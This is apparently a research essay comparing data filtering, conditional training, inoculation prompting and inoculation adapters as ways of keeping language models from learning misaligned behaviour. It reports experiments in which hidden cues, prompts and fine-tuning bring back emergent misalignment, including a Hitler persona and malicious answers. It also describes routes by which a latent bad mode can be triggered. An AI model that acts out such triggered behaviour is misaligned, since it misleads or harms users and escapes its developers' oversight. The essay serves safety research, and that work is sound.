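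Labelling has its own risk, because it teaches the model to act as the hostile AI when it sees the label for misaligned examples. Incidental cues might trigger the same behaviour, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data.

No published experiment has compared Turner's proposal with filtering on the same text. Tice and colleagues tried something close to it by introducing a new token that appeared only in stories about a well-behaved AI. When they addressed the model by that token, it chose misaligned actions somewhat less often than the unfiltered model, but ordinary aligned documents reduced those actions more. The stories contained far fewer direct descriptions of how the AI should act than those documents did, so the trial doesn't show whether the token itself caused the weaker result.

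Only the experiments with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags and the warnings in *Believe It or Not* directly test how a label affects what a model learns from new text, and both concern belief in facts. The reflections, the stories about AI and the clerk documents add new material rather than labels. They show that training text can change a model's choices in situations not covered in training, which makes it plausible that a label could too.

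To test this, the support company could remove every honest transcript about several products, then train one assistant on the remaining honest transcripts and another on all the remaining transcripts with labels. It could then compare how honest the two assistants are about those products. Training a third assistant on the remaining honest transcripts plus a few newly written honest chats about each of those products would show whether labelling the bad examples helps more than writing some good ones.

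## Whether misaligned behaviour can still be called up

An assistant that is honest about every product, including new ones, may still mislead customers if something in its input triggers that behaviour. Conditional training creates such a trigger, because the bad label alone makes the support assistant pitch the unneeded add-on as often as the misleading agents did. A filtered assistant is trained without those agents' replies and without labels.

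### Four routes to the misaligned mode

The most direct way to call up misaligned behaviour is to put the bad label into the model's input. Any user can do this if the label is an ordinary phrase. A control token is harder to supply, because the software that turns text into tokens can be set up not to create it from a user's message.

The model can also write the bad label itself. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by blocking the token during generation.

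Context that resembles the bad demonstrations can also call up misaligned behaviour, even without a label. After one bad reply, a network that had learned the labels perfectly would still copy what honest agents did next. A real network may not, especially where the label is missing, as it was after the first sentence in two of Korbak and colleagues' tasks. The support assistant might then imitate the mixed demonstrations as if they had no labels, and in that mixture one sales pitch makes another more likely.

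The remaining way to call up misaligned behaviour is later fine-tuning. Someone who has the model's weights can train it to misbehave on ordinary input. The model has already learned the behaviour, so it only has to learn to produce it without the label.

Blocking the token stops users from supplying the bad label and the model from writing it. It does not prevent suggestive context or further training from bringing out misaligned behaviour. The block is in the developer's software rather than in the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it.

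### Labelling bad examples in words

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of one-sided labelling in which the label is an instruction. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt to the bad examples, instructing the model to produce the behaviour they show. The developer leaves this prompt out at deployment.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to school mathematics questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to the Spanish half of the training data, the model never answered in Spanish. Marking the French half instead had the opposite effect.

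Deleting the Spanish half would presumably have worked too. But filtering wouldn't work in another of their experiments, where the aim was to teach only capital letters and every answer was in both Spanish and capitals, because removing the Spanish answers would have left no examples. When every example included the Spanish instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals, though the instruction somewhat weakened its tendency to use them.

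Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001 normally and 0.9 when told to. If we treat the language as a single choice, the training loss on a Spanish answer is −log 0.001 = 6.9 without the instruction and −log 0.9 = 0.1 with it. The pressure to raise the model's score for Spanish is 1 minus the probability, so it falls from 0.999 to 0.1. The model has little left to learn from the example, so its ordinary behaviour changes less.

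This explanation fits the finding that the instruction has to describe the behaviour. A meaningless string had little effect when the researchers attached it to every example of insecure code. "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish, but only after the researchers had taught the model that Bob speaks Spanish. The control tokens in conditional pretraining need no prior meaning, because the network learns what they mean from the contrast between good and bad text.

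Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards humans in ordinary conversation. The researchers tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. With all three, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example made the broad misbehaviour rare when they tested the models without that prompt.

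The models still wrote insecure code. The prompt described malice in general and suppressed only that. If the support company used the same prompt, its assistant might be polite and harmless in most conversations but still sell unneeded add-ons. A prompt that described the misleading pitch would match that behaviour better.

The broad misbehaviour was also easy to bring back. The prompt "You are evil" did so, which is unsurprising because it is close to the training prompt. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also did so to some degree, although neither had appeared in training and the second is an instruction to do good work. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish inoculation from unlearning, which aims to remove what a model has learned.

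### Triggers that nobody chose

*Conditional misalignment* examines how often such triggers arise. It tests three common remedies for emergent misalignment: inoculation, mixing the bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and used a language model to judge 100 answers to each.

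For the first mixing experiment, they wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set that was 20% poisonous fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. They then changed the questions so that a road trip became a fishing trip, and a question about making money quickly became one about doing so in the maritime industry. The model gave misaligned answers to three of these questions between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. Its accuracy on a test of truthfulness was the same as before the fine-tuning.

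The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The questions were unrelated to programming.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o | Question mentions the sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
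| 20% insecure code, GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o | Python format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 | Request mentions a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Good examples hid the misaligned behaviour much more than they reduced it. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue, but 25.0% of the time with it. The rate with the cue was only slightly lower when 20% of the data was insecure code. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and fell as the researchers added more, so testing with only one or two questions can mislead.

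Training on good conversations afterwards worked far better than mixing them in. The 0.41% rate came from only two of the eight questions, although GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning scored 0%. The two experiments also used different amounts of data, so the order of training may not explain the whole improvement.

In the last row of the table, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Earlier work had found no emergent misalignment in models trained this way. When the test question mentioned teaching materials, GPT-4.1 showed emergent misalignment, but GPT-4o showed almost none (0.3%).

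Plain imitation explains part of these results, because the situation s includes the subject and the format. In the recipe data, p(bad|s) is 1 for fish dishes and 0 for everything else, so a model that copied the data perfectly would poison only fish dishes. But the cue also affected conversations that had nothing to do with cooking, and the answers went beyond the misconduct in the training data.

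### Labels that coincide with other cues

The mixing experiments used unlabelled good and bad examples, so they don't test conditional training. They do show that a model can treat an incidental feature of the data as a label. If a developer added real labels to the recipes, every fish dish would get the bad label and every other dish the good one. The model could then fit the training data equally well by relying on the label or on the fish. At deployment, a question about fish under the good label would be a combination that never appeared in training.

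The support company could have the same problem. Suppose that all the misleading agents, and none of the honest ones, open with "Great news!". The network might learn to be honest when the label is good, when that greeting is absent, or partly both. If it gave the label and the greeting equal weight, a good label and the greeting would cancel out. The assistant would then behave like the overall mixture and pitch the add-on to 22% of customers. A customer might cause this just by quoting the greeting from an old chat.

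The company can prevent this by removing the greeting from the transcripts or by adding honest chats that contain it. The good label then appears with and without the greeting, so the greeting no longer predicts what a good reply looks like.

Filtering has a similar problem when the labeller's mistakes share a feature. If reviewers miss the lies about licence transfers, as in the earlier example, the filtered assistant could mislead customers on that subject and still pass a general test of honesty. In the code experiments, misalignment appeared under the cue with as little as 5% insecure code, and it is unclear how much smaller the share could be and still have this effect.

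*Conditional misalignment* points out that a tester who doesn't know the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue. But a developer who has labelled the data can write test questions using the subjects, phrases and formats of the examples labelled bad, whether those examples were used in training or deleted. This doesn't help with examples the labeller missed.

### Inoculated models under unexpected prompts

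The same researchers extended Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment by training eight copies of GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" prompt and testing them under system prompts without harmful instructions. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, and a prompt encouraging political incorrectness did so especially often. These prompts had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code. Across all the prompts they tried, including the original one, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

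A second dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. A model trained on this data without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data as a system prompt. Nine of the ten models they trained this way almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no system prompt. The researchers left the tenth, in which inoculation had failed, out of the later tests.

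When the inoculation prompt was restored, the nine models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, much more often than models without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the behaviour, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt. A model that had learned the meaning of the instruction would have avoided the behaviour when given the opposite instruction, so these models seem to have responded partly to the wording.

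The results varied a lot between models. Under the prompt about being funny, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. The effect on the eight standard questions was also much weaker. Models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation and 6% with it, rising to 13% when the inoculation prompt was present. With a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only prompts that closely resembled it still worked as triggers. The wording of the inoculation prompt therefore matters, but the researchers don't offer a way to predict which wordings are safe.

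Two changes to the training data made the triggers weaker. The first is to train the model on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt, which leaves it less to learn. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer affected the version trained on its own answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

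The second change is to include the reasoning that led to each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the exact prompt when it had trained on another model's reasoning and answers, and 6.3% when the researchers had deleted the reasoning. This is probably because the reasoning often gave a harmless motive, such as doing what the user had asked. The paper also compares these figures with 18.4% for training without reasoning, but that result comes from a separate dataset, so only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% isolates the effect of including the reasoning.

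Anthropic has tested inoculation in reinforcement learning with models that reason before they answer. According to *Conditional misalignment*, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use it in training its Claude models. Those tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they measured the model's default behaviour and not how it responds to triggers. In the same work, safety training on chats removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent.

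### Labels made of weights

An inoculation prompt is text, so a user can type something like it. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while it is attached.

One approach is to train an adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone, attach it to the model, freeze it, and then train a second adapter on the data for the actual task. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second one to learn it. The deployed model keeps only the second adapter.

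Riché and colleagues ran nine tests, on models from five families, of whether a model could learn a wanted behaviour without an unwanted one. In one test, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming reckless. The plain adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour but preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two other versions used gates, small trained components that adjust how strongly the adapter acts on each token. They preserved more of the wanted behaviour but suppressed the unwanted behaviour less. The confidence intervals for the averages are wide, so the size of any advantage over prompting is uncertain.

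Adapters also work where no prompt can produce the bad behaviour. A safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech even when prompted to, so a prompt can't make hateful examples less surprising to the model, but a developer can train an adapter that does.

Riché and colleagues looked for triggers in three of the nine tests. They tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its key words in a harmless way, or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought the unwanted behaviour back in models trained with inoculation prompts. The plain adapter added no triggers in any of the three. The simpler gated version added a few weak ones in one test, and the other gated version added clearly visible ones in two.

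The researchers wrote these prompts themselves and might have missed other kinds of trigger, so they had an automated auditor talk to the models and collected the user messages that had produced the most harm. These messages did not significantly raise misalignment above its original level in the models trained with the plain adapter or the simpler gated one. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that triggers are absent or much rarer. Each training example in their experiments combined wanted and unwanted behaviour, so they didn't test how adapters would handle a mixture of separate good and bad demonstrations.

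### Missing knowledge and suppressed tendencies

Filtering removes the misaligned examples, so the model has no label or adapter trained on them. How well this protects a model against later tampering depends on what the filter removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out knowledge by removing documents related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used only a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

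The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On four-option questions about the removed subject, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. When the questions didn't list the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the models on scientific text about the subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. One of those safeguards disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid this safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

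The filtered models still answered well when the input contained a passage with the answer, so a search tool could supply the information they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues say that someone able to train for 100 steps could probably train for thousands. They expect such a person's main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the collection they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

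Filtering out toxic and harmful text gave hardly any such protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' project, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of such answers.

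They suggest that the results differ because one experiment tested knowledge and the other tested a propensity, or tendency. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never read them can't work them out from the rest, so someone who wants to restore the knowledge has to supply it. A tendency to comply with harmful requests needs no particular facts, so a little training or a few examples can bring it out. This is a hypothesis, and the two experiments also differed in model size and in how the models were tested.

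Misleading a customer depends mostly on an assistant's tendencies, not on special knowledge. The honest transcripts contain the add-on's name, its price and what it does, and honest agents rightly recommend it to some customers. An assistant trained only on these transcripts therefore knows enough to recommend the add-on to customers it doesn't suit. Filtering would protect better against misconduct that requires uncommon knowledge, such as a complicated fraud that appears only in the deleted transcripts.

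Testing can also establish missing knowledge more firmly than it can rule out a suppressed tendency. If a model can't answer a question after extensive training on the subject, it probably never had the knowledge. But a model that behaves well under a hundred prompts may still misbehave on the next one.

A conditional model would probably be easier to push into misaligned behaviour than a filtered one, because it was trained to produce that behaviour as well as learning the facts. None of these experiments compares the two on the same data. Korbak and colleagues' adversarial tests don't settle the question either, because they kept the good token in place throughout.

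### The case for keeping a labelled bad mode

Roger Dearnaley argues that the misaligned mode is useful in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a response to Korbak and colleagues' paper. (P(DOOM) is his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He proposes labelling pretraining text with tags for deceit, criminality, power-seeking and other specific behaviours, and then forbidding the model to write the unwanted tags. The classifier that adds the tags would only have to recognise deception in existing text, whose writers can't adapt to it. This would be much easier than catching a capable AI system that is trying to deceive its overseers.

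Tags can help developers detect misaligned behaviour, because the software can read a tag's probability before setting it to zero. A rise in the deceit tag's probability would warn the developer that the conversation is pushing the model towards deception, even if no deceptive word has appeared yet. Safe Beam Search uses a warning token in much the same way.

However, detection doesn't require a misaligned mode. Xhonneux and colleagues' red flag token gives a similar warning without training the model to produce harmful answers. A tag can also only detect the kinds of misbehaviour that the labeller recognised, so the warning would stay low before the kind of lie that was skilful enough for reviewers to approve.

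The other benefits do depend on the model having learned the behaviour. Researchers can switch on deception in an isolated system to check whether a new safety test catches it. A developer can also allow different behaviour in different products. A fiction-writing tool might need to write convincing liars and criminals, while a customer-service assistant should never write angry replies. Dearnaley suggests that software could make a tag less likely without forbidding it, or change the rules during a conversation. Filtering would require a separate model for each set of rules.

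One commenter objected that a software bug or leaked weights could then produce a maximally misaligned system. Another worried about having a simple switch for bad behaviour at all. For the support assistant, much depends on the type of label. The table gives the share of first replies that contain the pitch, assuming perfect labels and enough data.

| Software fault | Filtering | Good and bad labels | Bad label only |
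|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The usual label is missing | No label to lose | 22% | No label to lose |
| The bad label appears by mistake | No such label | 90% | 90% |

The 22% figure depends on the model also having seen some unlabelled examples and learned the overall mixture from them. One-sided labelling is safer when a label is missing, because the model normally receives unlabelled input. Neither kind of labelling protects against software that inserts the bad label.

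Dearnaley accepts much of the objection. He would keep such a mode in a carefully isolated system, and he thinks it unwise to publish the weights of a model with a criminality tag. Before publishing, a developer could train a second model to imitate the first with that tag permanently off, so the second model would never train on the misaligned mode's output. But models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated, as in Nief and colleagues' experiment with animals and number sequences, so the developer would still need to test the second model for misaligned behaviour.

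He also acknowledges that an adversary can probably find text that the model's internal classifier misjudges, so the method is unlikely to stop skilled and deliberate attacks. He proposes it for systems with roughly human-level ability, because a much more capable system might invent kinds of misconduct that no tag covers.

Filtering is the better choice when the developer publishes the model's weights or gives them to customers. Labelling leaves a working misaligned mode in the model, and the recipient can remove any block on the tokens that call it up. A determined recipient could still train a filtered model to mislead people, but they would have to do that training themselves. Where the danger lies in specific knowledge, filtering also makes the recipient's task much harder.

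A developer who runs the model on its own servers can control the tokens, monitor their probabilities and limit who can fine-tune the model. Conditional training is reasonable there if the bad examples improve the product enough to justify the risk of a bug or theft. That risk depends on what the misaligned mode could do. A stolen support assistant that oversells add-ons would be a nuisance, but a stolen model that had practised breaking into computer systems could do serious damage. When trusted users need dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it in a separate database that only those users can reach, rather than in the model. The developer can then withdraw access without retraining the model.
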